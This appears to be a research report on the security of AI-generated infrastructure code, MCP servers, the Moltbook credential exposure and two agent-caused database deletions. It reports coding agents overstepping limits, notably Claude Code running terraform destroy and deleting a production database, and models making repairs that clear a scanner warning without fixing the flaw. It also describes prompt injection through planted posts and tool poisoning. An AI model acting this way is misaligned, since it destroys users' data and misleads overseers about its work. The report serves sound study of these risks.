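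The paper compares the best model's compliance of 95% to 100% with 23% to 43% for people. The human figures are the best scores among the published roles, five of 21 rules for Tomcat and three of seven for MongoDB, so most human roles would have done worse. The people who wrote those roles were not trying to meet this list, whereas the models were given it. A person given the same list might also have met most of it. The experiment shows that a detailed list can raise one model's role from slightly below average to nearly full compliance without retraining.

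All the models, including GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier, so the failure of 12 out of 16 to handle a long list of requirements is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer models may still omit Ansible Vault, since that depends on what a model does when nobody mentions secrets, but this also needs a new test.

Training can also improve the results. Li, Grella and colleagues (2025), in *GENSIAC*, trained the older open model CodeLlama on examples of weaknesses in infrastructure files. Its best score for recognising them, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.303 to 0.858. A model that can recognise a weakness may still reproduce it, as the agents described earlier did when they copied bugs they could identify.

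### Why one scanner passes what another fails

Konala and colleagues checked a fixed list of rules. Most other studies rely on whatever rules a scanner includes, which can determine the result.

In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write Terraform files for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks on Amazon's cloud. They used prompts with no security instructions, general instructions, and detailed instructions that named individual scanner rules and the settings needed to satisfy them. They then scanned every file that passed Terraform's validity check.

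With the detailed prompts, 23.1% of the files from Claude Opus 4.5 (which the paper calls Claude Opus 4) passed Checkov, and 92.5% passed Trivy. A file failed Checkov if it broke any of the scanner's rules for Amazon's cloud, but it failed Trivy only if it had a finding of medium severity or above.

The results for the three large models show how the outcomes overlap:

| Model, with detailed prompts | Files | Passed both | Passed only Trivy | Passed neither |
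|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 134 | 31 | 93 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 2 | 82 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 2 | 22 | 122 |

No file passed Checkov and failed Trivy, so Checkov was the stricter scanner in this experiment. Many of its most frequent findings were storage buckets that sent no notification when their contents changed (583 failures) or kept no copy in another region (534). The library could reasonably decide that it needs neither setting for a bucket of posters for past events, though both might be essential for medical records.

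The choice of scanner also affects how the models compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 look almost equally poor under Checkov, which passes 1.9% and 1.4% of their files, respectively. Trivy passes 79.2% of Gemini's files but only 16.4% of GPT-5.4's.

More detailed security instructions did not always help. For Claude, the number of files that passed Trivy rose from four with no instructions to 105 with general ones and 124 with detailed ones. For GPT-5.4, it rose from two to 51, then fell to 24. Vargas and colleagues attribute the fall to more elaborate set-ups, such as encrypted logs with their own keys, whose parts referred to each other in ways that Trivy could not resolve. The scan may understate how well some of those files were protected.

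Shaw used three scanners, which reduces the influence of any one set of rules but does not establish which findings matter. A small panel of experts apparently cannot settle that either. Shaw had three cloud-security practitioners rate a sample of the scenarios, partly on whether each posed a relevant security question, and their agreement on that point was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.059). A ratio such as 3.50 is therefore best read as a difference in how often files depart from common rules. The difference in actual danger could be larger or smaller.

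### Repairs that clear the warning and leave the problem

Teams often pass a scanner's warning back to a model and ask for a fix. If the warning disappears, they may assume the problem is solved.

In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026), the outside researcher who corrected Shaw's account of the prompts, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a file that set up servers with unencrypted disks. The model's repair removed the servers' public addresses but left the disks unencrypted. A hurried reviewer might accept this change because it looks like a sensible security improvement. A second scan caught the mistake, and the model corrected the encryption setting once it was given the result.

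Chauhan tested three models on repairing 70 faulty files from Checkov's own test collection. Between 32% and 50% of single-attempt repairs removed the targeted warning without adding a new one. When the models were given the scan results and up to two more attempts, the range rose to 68% to 92%. Chauhan also used Checkov to judge the repairs, so a change that only hid the problem from Checkov would have counted as a success.

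*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) looked for such changes. The researchers asked three older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for 96 repairs each, some to real projects and others to files with a single planted defect. Gemini's repairs removed the targeted warning in 83.3% of cases, but only 10.4% left a file with no warnings at all. The second figure counts less against the model because the prompt told it to fix one finding and leave everything unrelated alone.

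The more important test compared Terraform's plans before and after the repair. This was possible for only 14 of each model's repairs to real projects, often because the projects depended on parts missing from the test environment. People who reviewed these repairs judged that ten of Gemini's 14, nine of GPT-4o's and eight of Claude's had removed the warning without fixing the problem. In most of Gemini's cases, the model had rearranged a set of permissions so that the rule no longer matched, but left the overly broad permission in place. Alsaid and colleagues call these "deceptive fixes", though the study doesn't show that any model intended to deceive.

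The share is 57% to 71%, but the evidence is too narrow to support a general rate. Nine of Gemini's ten cases involve one Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11. The problem did not appear in any of Gemini's 23 repairs to planted defects that reached this stage, or in 31 further repairs to real projects that became testable when the researchers supplied the missing parts. Adding those 31 to the original 14 makes the share for real projects ten out of 45, or 22%.

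Sources also disagree about what the rule checks. Alsaid and colleagues describe it as a rule against unlimited permissions. Vargas and colleagues list it as a check that a network keeps traffic logs, and Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes a similarly numbered rule the same way. If the rule checks for logs, the judges measured nine repairs against the wrong aim, and the broad permissions were a problem unrelated to the warning. Without those nine, only one of Gemini's five remaining repairs to real projects hid the problem.

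The failure is still plausible because a scanner rule matches a pattern in the file, and an edit can remove the pattern without removing the risk. For permissions, a safer test is to compare what each account can do before and after the change.

Repeated repair can also break settings that were already correct. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) followed 5,968 runs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large wrote a Terraform file and revised it up to five times after seeing error reports. In 13.8% of the runs, or 3.3% by a stricter count, a security check that had passed at one step failed at the next.

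In the paper's example, two storage buckets are encrypted, and a revision removes the encryption from one of them. The looser count records a failure because the check now fails somewhere in the file. The stricter count does not, because the check still passes for the other bucket. Agyekum and Santos prefer the stricter figure and regard most of the remaining cases as effects of the measurement. But a bucket in their example did lose its encryption, so the true rate probably lies between the two figures.

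The revisions raised the average share of checks passed from 73% to a peak of 83% after the fourth revision. A team that looks only at the total could still miss that a storage bucket lost its encryption during the revisions, and applying that version makes the same change to the real system.

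## Connectors between models and services: studies of MCP servers

A connector between a model and a service, unlike an infrastructure file, can act every time the model calls it, and its code may run on someone else's computer. The main standard for such connectors is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Developers download the project's main software development kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

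MCP servers are mostly glue code. *From REST to MCP* (2025) studied 116 official servers and classified 92% as bare wrappers, which pass requests on to an interface the service already had.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a town library connects an AI assistant to its events calendar through an MCP server, and a librarian asks the assistant to move Thursday's story hour to three o'clock.

The assistant application first asks the server for its tools. The server returns a list with each tool's name, description and expected inputs. In outline, one entry reads:

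```
name: move_event
description: Change the start time of an event
inputs: event_number, new_time
```

The application gives this list to the model along with the librarian's request. The model chooses `move_event` and supplies the event number and the new time, and the application sends the call to the server. The server then calls the calendar service with its own credential, which the library stored when it set up the connector. The server returns a result, such as "Event 212 moved to 15:00", which the application adds to the text the model works from.

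The calendar service receives only the server's credential with each request, so it cannot distinguish the librarian from a volunteer who should have read-only access. If the server doesn't check who sent the request either, the volunteer can make any change the credential permits. An overly broad credential may permit far more than calendar changes.

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), divides the checks as follows:

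| Step | Check | Who should make it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server lists its tools | Show the user which tools the model can use | Application | Recommended |
| The model chooses a tool and inputs | Show the inputs and ask for confirmation of sensitive actions | Application | Recommended |
| The server receives the call | Check the inputs, the caller's access and the rate of calls | Server | Required |
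| The result returns | Remove unsafe content | Server | Required |
| The result returns | Validate the result | Application | Recommended |

Even a required check can be missing, because a server that skips it still works. The protocol only recommends human approval. Its July 2026 version also lets a server pause during a call and ask the user to confirm, for example before it deletes data, but only if the server's developer has built that in.

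The tool list may also change after the library has approved it. The server should then notify subscribed applications. However, if `move_event` keeps its name and description but starts to do something else, the list stays the same, so the server has no change to announce.

### Abandoned connectors

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the first large count of MCP servers and clients in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. They collected entries from six online marketplaces in mid-2025 and merged duplicates, which left 16,950 servers and 363 client programs. They discarded 8,890 servers (52.4%) as invalid or low-value and kept 8,401 projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients).

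An automatic filter made most of these decisions. It removed placeholders, unmodified templates and copies, and projects with no commit in the past 12 months. Guo and colleagues checked 500 entries by hand and report that the filter identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy. They did not test for exploitable flaws, so the study has no count of confirmed vulnerabilities.

The paper describes many of the discarded projects as abandoned, but MCP was less than a year old at the time, so a server with no commits for 12 months would have been older than the protocol. The same problem affects the finding that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for over a year, which also conflicts with the paper's own filter. Many of the discarded entries were probably never finished. Placeholders that nobody installs make a marketplace harder to search but add no security debt.

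Later studies have better evidence of connectors that worked and then stopped. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked remote servers for 12 weeks, and the share of valid ones fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested running servers on the public internet and found that 41.6% had disappeared about 72 hours later, though some may have been short experiments or only temporarily offline. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) tried to fetch the source code of 17,190 servers from GitHub, but the repositories for 2,548 of them (15%) could no longer be found.

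A connector that still works after its maintainer has left is a security problem, whereas one that has stopped working is mostly a nuisance. If somebody discovers a flaw in the library's calendar server, or in a package it depends on, no fix will arrive. The connector was acceptable when the library installed it and is now unsafe, even though nobody at the library has changed its code. A scan of the library's own files would probably not find this kind of security debt.

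The library could often switch to another connector, but somebody would first have to notice that the current one needs replacing. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 124,267 servers on 17 marketplaces and extracted 1.33 million tools from their code. They estimate that 98.5% of the tools have at least one alternative that does the same job. For example, 18 tools send email through Gmail, and the projects those tools belong to had last changed between 15 and 480 days before the researchers collected the data.

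### Servers that change under the same name

Kraishan's census, published in September 2026, covers all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry as of August. Of these, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared the versions' descriptions, software packages and network addresses, and found a change in 51.1% of the 8,900. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. In 370 cases (4.2%), the server's address moved to a different host under the same registry name. The protocol does not notify applications already using the server.

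Most of these changes are probably harmless. A corrected spelling mistake in a description counts as a silent change, and 36.4% of the servers had changed their descriptions. Kraishan expects most of the 370 moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The percentages exclude servers with only one version. Across the whole registry, silent changes affect about 17% of servers and changes of host 1.7%.

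*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found that most entries were stable. Only 11.9% of entries changed at all within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. A randomly chosen connector will therefore probably keep the same registry entry for months.

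However, Kraishan and Bharti both measured registry records, which omit the tool definitions that the model reads. *MCPEvol-Bench* examined the tools and found much more change. In the latest versions of the servers it followed, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

With a remote server, such a change can reach the library without its staff doing anything. The address in the configuration file stays the same, but the software is no longer what somebody reviewed at installation. A connector installed on the library's own computers is easier to control, because staff can pin its version as with any other dependency.

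For remote servers, Kraishan recommends that applications record the host they first connected to and warn the user if it changes. Bharti recommends reviewing a server's description again whenever its digital fingerprint changes, and periodically checking the whole registry. Concentrating on the 5% of servers that changed most in the past would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions change next. None of these measures would detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same address and description.

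Silent change may still be a useful warning sign. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding in Kraishan's code scan. Kraishan suggests that both reflect loose development practices, but does not claim that one causes the other.

### Scanner findings and confirmed flaws

For the scan, Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and searched it for 31 patterns in eight classes of weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 15.2% of servers, and 11.1% had a finding that Kraishan classed as high-severity. One person then judged 294 findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes. Of these, 165 were genuine and 129 (44%) were false alarms.

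| Class of weakness | Servers flagged | Genuine when checked | Corrected share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Unchecked outgoing requests | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Unchecked input in commands or code | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Unsafe handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
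| Passing on the caller's token | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |

The 44% figure overstates the share of false alarms because the sample gave rare classes the same weight as common ones. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged lowers the share to about 32%. After the corrections, Kraishan estimates that 7.6% of servers have a high-severity weakness. Kraishan did not run any of the servers, so "genuine" means that the code contained the weakness, not that anyone could exploit it.

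The eighth class was tool poisoning, the most discussed MCP-specific attack, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. The scanner found no cases in 14,353 servers, although its patterns could have missed disguised wording. Ordinary problems, such as settings that leave a server open to the network, were more common.

*Exposed by Design* reports a much higher rate of missing logins, with 91.8% of the running servers it audited lacking OAuth, a common standard for granting programs access. It only examined servers that were reachable from the internet, whereas Kraishan's sample includes many that run on a user's own machine. A server without OAuth may also use another kind of key, or offer only public information such as a library's opening hours. More worryingly, 687 tools could run system commands without any access controls.

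*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to confirming that flaws are exploitable. It examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. Its system, SCAN-MCP, uses language models and conventional code analysis to look for ways untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation, such as reading files or running commands. A finding counted as a report if the system could also propose a test and predict its effect. The system produced 27,123 reports. The largest groups were access control failures (9,111) and injection flaws (8,669), in which input changes what a program executes.

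The researchers checked the 150 reports from a random sample of 100 servers. They ran the proposed tests in an isolated environment and confirmed 124 reports (82.7%). Some of the other tests needed a login or storage service that the researchers did not have, so the 26 unconfirmed reports were not all false alarms.

Neither the 27,123 reports nor 82.7% of that number should be read as a count of vulnerabilities. The sampled servers averaged 1.5 reports each, compared with 2.7 in the full collection, so the sample seems to under-represent the servers with the most reports. The system also misses flaws. With its filters turned off, it produced 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and the researchers confirmed 168 of them, including 44 that the full system had left out.

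Nearly a third of all reports involved two or more tools on the same server. In an invented example, one library tool saves draft notices without checking them, because drafts are private. Another publishes everything in the drafts folder, because its developer assumed that staff had approved the contents. Each tool seems reasonable on its own, but together they let unchecked text onto the website. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 of 20 multi-tool reports in the sample. When they ran only the last tool in each sequence, none of the 19 effects occurred, so a reviewer who examined the tools one by one could easily have missed the problem.

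What counts as a flaw also depends on who can call the tools. Zha and colleagues assume that an attacker can call them, so a server designed to run commands can count as vulnerable because it runs them. This assumption is reasonable for a server open to the internet, but less clearly so for one that only its owner's assistant can reach, although outside text that influences the model could still cause harm.

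Zha and colleagues also ran Semgrep, the scanner used in several of the pull-request studies, on the same 100 servers. They confirmed only 27 of its 141 reports (19%). The pull-request studies examined different code and used different criteria for a genuine flaw, but this result is a reason to trust their comparisons between groups more than their absolute counts.

Publicly recorded vulnerabilities are far fewer. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 that had been disclosed by February 2026, 87.5% of them rated critical or high in severity. People may be more likely to report serious flaws, so that percentage probably doesn't apply to MCP flaws in general.

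### Approval before a tool runs

If a server lacks a check, the application may still be able to stop a harmful call. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (July 2026), Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi examined how many applications let users stop such calls. They studied 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub with at least ten stars. They recorded whether each application had certain controls and did not look for vulnerabilities, so an error in their data would be a control wrongly marked as present or absent rather than a vulnerability reported by mistake.

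A language model labelled the applications from their code. In the cases it decided, its labels matched human labels 98.3% of the time in a set of 50 applications and 96.5% of the time in a later check of 30. The researchers resolved most of the undecided cases by hand.

Among the applications studied, 90.8% keep a log of MCP activity and 77.2% let users choose in advance which servers or tools are active. Only 37.2% have a step that stops a tool from running until the user approves. One in five has neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools, so the model can call any connected tool.

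A list of permitted tools would not protect the library if `move_event` were on it and the tool's behaviour later changed. Approval lets a person stop each call, but some applications offer an "always allow" option, so the share of applications in which people review every call is probably below 37.2%. The prompt also shows only the request, so it would look normal even if the server sent the calendar's contents somewhere else after the librarian clicked "approve".

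Majeed and colleagues also found no standard name for the file that lists an application's MCP servers. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appears in only 30.7% of the applications that use such a file. An organisation that wants to replace its abandoned connectors may therefore have trouble finding them all.

### Who wrote the servers

These studies measure weaknesses in the software that agents use, regardless of who wrote it. None compares agent-written servers with human-written ones, so they cannot show whether agent authorship made the software better or worse.

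Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, detected AI assistance in 28% of 19,388 public MCP servers. Among new servers, the share rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein did not test the servers' security.

Kraishan found somewhat more weaknesses in older repositories, which are less likely to be AI-written if Stein's trend holds for the registry. But older code may also follow outdated practices, so this is weak evidence that agents write more secure code.

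*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) comes closest to the missing comparison, although it does not concern MCP. It compared code that was probably AI-generated with similar human code in real projects and found that the security differences depended on the programming language. Researchers could do the same for connectors by combining Stein's method of detecting AI assistance with a scan like Kraishan's, and comparing servers of similar age, size and language. They would have to repeat the scan, because Kraishan's published data do not identify the servers with findings.

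## Moltbook: an AI-written service that exposed its users' credentials

Authorship is much clearer for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, because its founder, Matt Schlicht, has said publicly that AI wrote all of its code. The site launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there, and people are only supposed to watch.

Schlicht wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code for @moltbook." Wiz, a cloud-security company, quotes the post in *Hacking Moltbook*, a report of its own investigation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box*, adds that Schlicht's own AI agent built the site from his instructions. Neither account explains who chose the database settings or whether anyone checked them.

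Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a way to read and change its entire production database without logging in. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly found the same flaw independently, and 404 Media reported it before Wiz published its account on 2 February.

### A database that the browser reaches directly

Many websites run a program between the visitor's browser and the database. This program checks who is making each request, and only it holds the database password. Moltbook instead used Supabase, which hosts databases and automatically gives each one an interface that a web page can call directly. The developer doesn't have to write the program in between, but the database itself must then check each request.

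The page needs a key to call the interface, and every visitor's browser receives that key in the page's code. Wiz found Moltbook's key there and notes that this was not in itself a security failure. Such a key is meant to be public and does little more than identify the project, as long as the database has rules for what the key's holder can do. The administrator's token in the ventilation script, by contrast, should never have been in the file.

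Supabase's *Row Level Security*, a guide for developers, describes two layers of rules. A grant determines whether a type of user, such as a visitor who has not signed in, can read or change a table at all. A policy determines which rows that user can reach, but it only takes effect if row-level security is on for that table. Suppose that the town library keeps its loans in such a database. In outline, the set-up needs three steps:

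```
create the table "loans" (reader, title, due date)
turn on row-level security for "loans"
add a policy: signed-in readers see only their own rows
```

If the agent completes only the first step, the website works. When a reader opens the "My loans" page, it requests that reader's rows and shows the right books. But a different request with the same public key can return everyone's loans, because Supabase's default at the time gave all visitors full access to each new table.

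If the agent completes the first two steps but forgets the policy, the page comes up empty and somebody notices immediately. An omission that leaves the data unprotected is harder to spot because the page still works. A coding agent that keeps revising until the page works gets no error message about this more dangerous mistake.

In Moltbook's database, the row-level rules were missing.

### What Wiz could read and change

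Wiz estimates that about 4.75 million records were open. The most sensitive were these:

| Data | Amount | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' access tokens | 1.5 million | Anyone could act as any agent on Moltbook |
| Records of the agents' owners | More than 17,000 | Private email addresses became readable |
| Sign-ups for a planned developer product | 29,631 email addresses | The same |
| Private conversations between agents | 4,060 | Some contained keys for other services, including OpenAI |

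The 1.5 million tokens belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each, and nothing stopped one person from registering agents in bulk. There were also fewer working agents than tokens. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found posts or comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days, less than 4% of the registered number.

Wiz gives a total of 35,000 email addresses, although the owners and sign-ups together number more than 46,000. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) mentions the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners", and adding those to the 29,631 sign-ups gives roughly Wiz's total. Most of the owner records therefore probably had no email address.

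Wiz reported the flaw to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on 31 January. At 23:29 the site closed the tables that held tokens and owners' details, and at 00:13 it closed those with private messages and votes. Wiz then found it could still edit any post, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. A few minutes later Wiz found more open tables, including the sign-ups, and Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, just under three hours after the report.

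Wiz traces the problem to "a single Supabase configuration setting", but the repair took four rounds because each table needs its own rules. Wiz does not say when the exposure began, but it lasted three to four days if the tables were open from launch.

Closing the tables did not cancel tokens that people had already copied, and O'Reilly doubted that Moltbook would issue new ones. In Gizmodo's *It Turns Out 'Social Media for AI Agents' Is a Security Nightmare*, O'Reilly points out that new tokens would lock out every agent, and that Schlicht could not deliver replacements unless he had contact details for each owner.

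Moltbook apparently reset every agent's token. According to Li, the site was offline for about 44 hours, and the tokens had been reset when it returned on 3 February. One passage in Li's paper does not fit this, because it describes automated agents that resumed without manual reconfiguration. But VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* also reports a forced reset of every agent's key.

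The reset could not revoke the OpenAI keys and other outside credentials in the private messages. Their owners had to replace each one at the service that issued it, but first they had to know that their agent had sent it to another agent.

### Why an agent's token matters more

A stolen Moltbook token, like one for an ordinary forum, let the thief post under someone else's name but did not give access to the owner's email or files. The additional danger comes from what the real agent does with the text it reads on the site.

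Moltbook's agents mainly use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on the owner's computer, connects to messaging services and carries out tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent takes part. The owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook. Every 30 minutes, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or post.

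In a hypothetical case, a shopkeeper's agent answers customers' emails and also visits Moltbook. A thief who has its Moltbook token publishes a post in its name, with a note to forward the day's emails to a new address. On its next visit, the agent reads its own earlier posts, including this one. If it treats the note as an instruction, it forwards the emails from the shopkeeper's account, which the thief never had access to. O'Reilly described this kind of risk to Gizmodo and warned that someone could attempt it with hundreds of thousands of agents at once. Until Moltbook blocked changes to posts, anyone could rewrite a post that agents were going to read, even without a token.

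It is uncertain how many agents would have obeyed a planted post. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked changes to Moltbook's instructions and found that agents acted promptly on steps in the checklist but ignored general advice until it was added to the checklist. A planted post might therefore have had little effect on most of the agents that read it. Tampering with the checklist would have been far more serious, but Wiz demonstrated changes only to a post.

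Owners could limit the damage in advance. Lichtenberg reports that some enthusiasts bought small separate computers to isolate their agents. That protects the files on the main computer, but not an email account connected to the agent.

### Possible access and known misuse

Wiz read data, changed one post as a test and says it later deleted everything it had collected. Neither Wiz nor O'Reilly reports that anyone else stole tokens or took over an agent through the database.

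There is only weak evidence that nobody exploited the flaw. Two parties found it independently within days of the launch, and Wiz needed only minutes, so others may have found it. Neither party's account draws on records of who had accessed the database. Wiz also warns that the exposure casts doubt on all the posts, votes and scores from that period, since an outsider could have altered them.

The other kinds of abuse on Moltbook are not signs of stolen tokens. The site had no way to verify that an account belonged to an AI agent, so people could register and post themselves. Li examined six themes that had attracted wide attention, including an invented religion, and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced roughly 30% of the comments Li collected, almost entirely on 5 February, after Moltbook had closed the tables and reset the tokens.

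Agents published some credentials themselves in posts and comments, so better database access rules would not have protected them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings there that looked like access keys, from 101 agents, though some may have been placeholders.

### How much AI authorship explains

Wiz cofounder Ami Luttwak called the flaw a classic byproduct of vibe coding, Reuters reported. Wiz sells security for the kind of cloud service that Moltbook used, so it benefits if people worry about such flaws. However, its findings about the database do not depend on whether vibe coding caused the flaw.

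People make the same mistake without AI. Packt's *Understanding security on views and manually created tables*, a section of a Supabase textbook, warns that tables created with raw database commands lack the protection given to tables created in Supabase's control panel, and that some developers assume they have it. Three weeks before Moltbook launched, Supabase (2026) published a review of its security work that listed warning labels, email alerts and weekly reports for unprotected tables. Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*, which describes one of its automatic checks, classifies such a table as an error and calls full public access "critically unsafe".

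A company is unlikely to build so many warnings for a rare mistake. But none of these sources gives the share of human-built sites with unprotected tables, so they don't establish whether AI-built sites have the problem more often. It is also unclear whether Schlicht received any of the warnings. The weekly report may have come too late, because Wiz found the flaw within four days of the launch, but the labels should have been visible in the control panel.

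AI authorship may still have made the mistake more likely. Supabase's control panel turned on row-level security for new tables by default, but other tools did not. A coding agent that creates tables with commands can easily bypass the safer default that a beginner using the control panel would have gotten. If Moltbook's tables were created this way, the choice of tool mattered as much as the model's knowledge of security.

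Probably more important, nobody who understood the access rules seems to have read the result. When Supabase (2026) announced a new default in April, it explained that the old one dated from a time when a person reviewed each database change and turned on protection along the way. Agents and scripts now create tables too, often without human review. Schlicht described his contribution as a vision for the technical architecture. According to Gizmodo, when O'Reilly told Schlicht about the flaw, he replied that he would have AI try to fix it.

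Speed also mattered, though AI authorship explains only part of it. An agent can shorten the time between an idea and a public website, so people have fewer chances to ask about access rules. But the damage grew because more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, according to Li. A popular site built by people could have grown as quickly.

The public accounts do not include Schlicht's instructions or a log of the agent's work. The model may never have mentioned access rules, or it may have recommended them and received no answer. The AI-written service went public without a basic protection, but no human team built the same site for comparison, so the case does not show whether a person writing the same code in the same hurry would have included it.

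*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the publicly deployed AI-written applications it examined. It rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high, and access control failures were among the main groups. Moltbook's flaw was therefore not an isolated case, although the 91.0% covers vulnerabilities of every kind, not just open databases. Asking for production-ready code and giving the agent a security-hardened set of tools reduced vulnerabilities the most, which suggests that the way people set up an agent considerably affects how secure its code is.

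Supabase's new default addresses the cause more directly by keeping new tables out of reach of the public interface until the developer explicitly grants access. The company scheduled the change for new projects from 30 May 2026 and for existing projects on 30 October. Existing tables keep their old permissions, so a table that an agent left open in January remains exposed until someone restricts access to it.

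The protection from the new default also depends on how agents respond to errors. When a request fails because a grant is missing, the error message includes the command to add it, so that an agent can correct itself. If the agent runs that command but does not turn on row-level security, every visitor can read the table again. Supabase therefore tells developers to treat the grant, row-level security and the policies as a single unit.

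## Two production databases deleted by coding agents

Moltbook's database stayed open for days, and the flaw could do harm only if someone found and used it. In two other incidents in early 2026, a coding agent working on something else ran a single command that immediately deleted a live database. Reviewing a pull request could not have caught either command, because neither was part of the code the agent left behind.

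Both owners published their own accounts, which remain the main sources. Neither published a full record of the agent's session.

### Terraform's state file

The first incident depended on a detail of Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool with three main commands. `plan` compares the project's files with what already exists and lists the differences, `apply` makes the changes, and `destroy` removes everything the project manages. Before `apply` or `destroy` changes anything, Terraform shows what it will do and waits for someone to type "yes", unless the command includes the auto-approve option.

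Terraform relies on a state file to know what exists. This file links each item in the project to a real item in the cloud, and Terraform does not search the account for anything the file leaves out. Suppose the town library has one database and one web server, both described in its Terraform files and both running. What the commands do depends on which state file is in the folder:

| State file in the folder | Effect of `apply` | Effect of `destroy` |
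|---|---|---|
| Current | No change | Removes the database and server |
| Missing | Creates a second database and server | Removes nothing |
| New, listing only the duplicates | No change | Removes the duplicates |
| Old, listing only the originals | No change | Removes the originals |

The last two rows look the same when you run `apply`, but running `destroy` clears up a mistake in one case and takes the library offline in the other. Teams usually keep the state file in shared storage so that every computer uses the same one. A file on one person's laptop works equally well, but only while that person keeps using the same laptop.

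### DataTalks.Club, 26 February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and ran its course platform by himself on Amazon's cloud, AWS. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes how he lost that data while using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a different website to AWS.

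Grigorev's first decision was to put the new website into the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. The agent recommended a separate project, but he overruled it because sharing a private network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Terraform commands meant for the small website could now also affect the course platform.

He had also recently changed computers. He assumed the state file was in shared storage, but it was on the old machine. When the agent ran `plan` at about ten in the evening, Terraform found no record of an existing system, so its plan was to build everything again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls a list of about a hundred new resources where he expected five or six. He was running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests, so it ran `apply` before he could react. He stopped it, but it had already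 created some duplicates.

Grigorev then asked the agent to identify the new resources with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. His original post mentions neither instruction.

While the agent was deleting, Grigorev fetched an archive of the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev did not notice that this replaced the new state file with the old one. The replacement moved the project from the third row of the table to the fourth.

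Some duplicates were hard to delete one at a time, so the agent turned to `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev. At about eleven o'clock, the command removed the live platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

His two accounts differ on this last step. In the post, the agent announces the command and he does not stop it, while in the interview, the agent suggests it and he agrees. The difference matters for deciding who chose to run `destroy`, but he does not mention in either account that he looked at a list of what it would remove.

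Grigorev was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at two. He could see a record of the latest one but could not open it. To report the problem, he had to buy a higher support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS support confirmed that the request was to delete everything, and that the automated snapshots had been deleted with the database. Support also found a snapshot that did not appear in his console, and AWS made it available about 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

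"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote. He had let the agent run commands whose output he should have read, trusted backups that he had never fully tested, and left the database too easy to delete. In his interview with Nolan (2026) for *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, he still blamed the process that let the agent reach production, rather than the agent, and said he hoped others would adopt the safeguards.

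That verdict is a little generous to the agent. Grigorev had asked it to delete duplicates, but it chose a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, shortly after it had replaced that file. The agent had the information needed to see the danger, which Grigorev lacked when he approved the command or let it pass.

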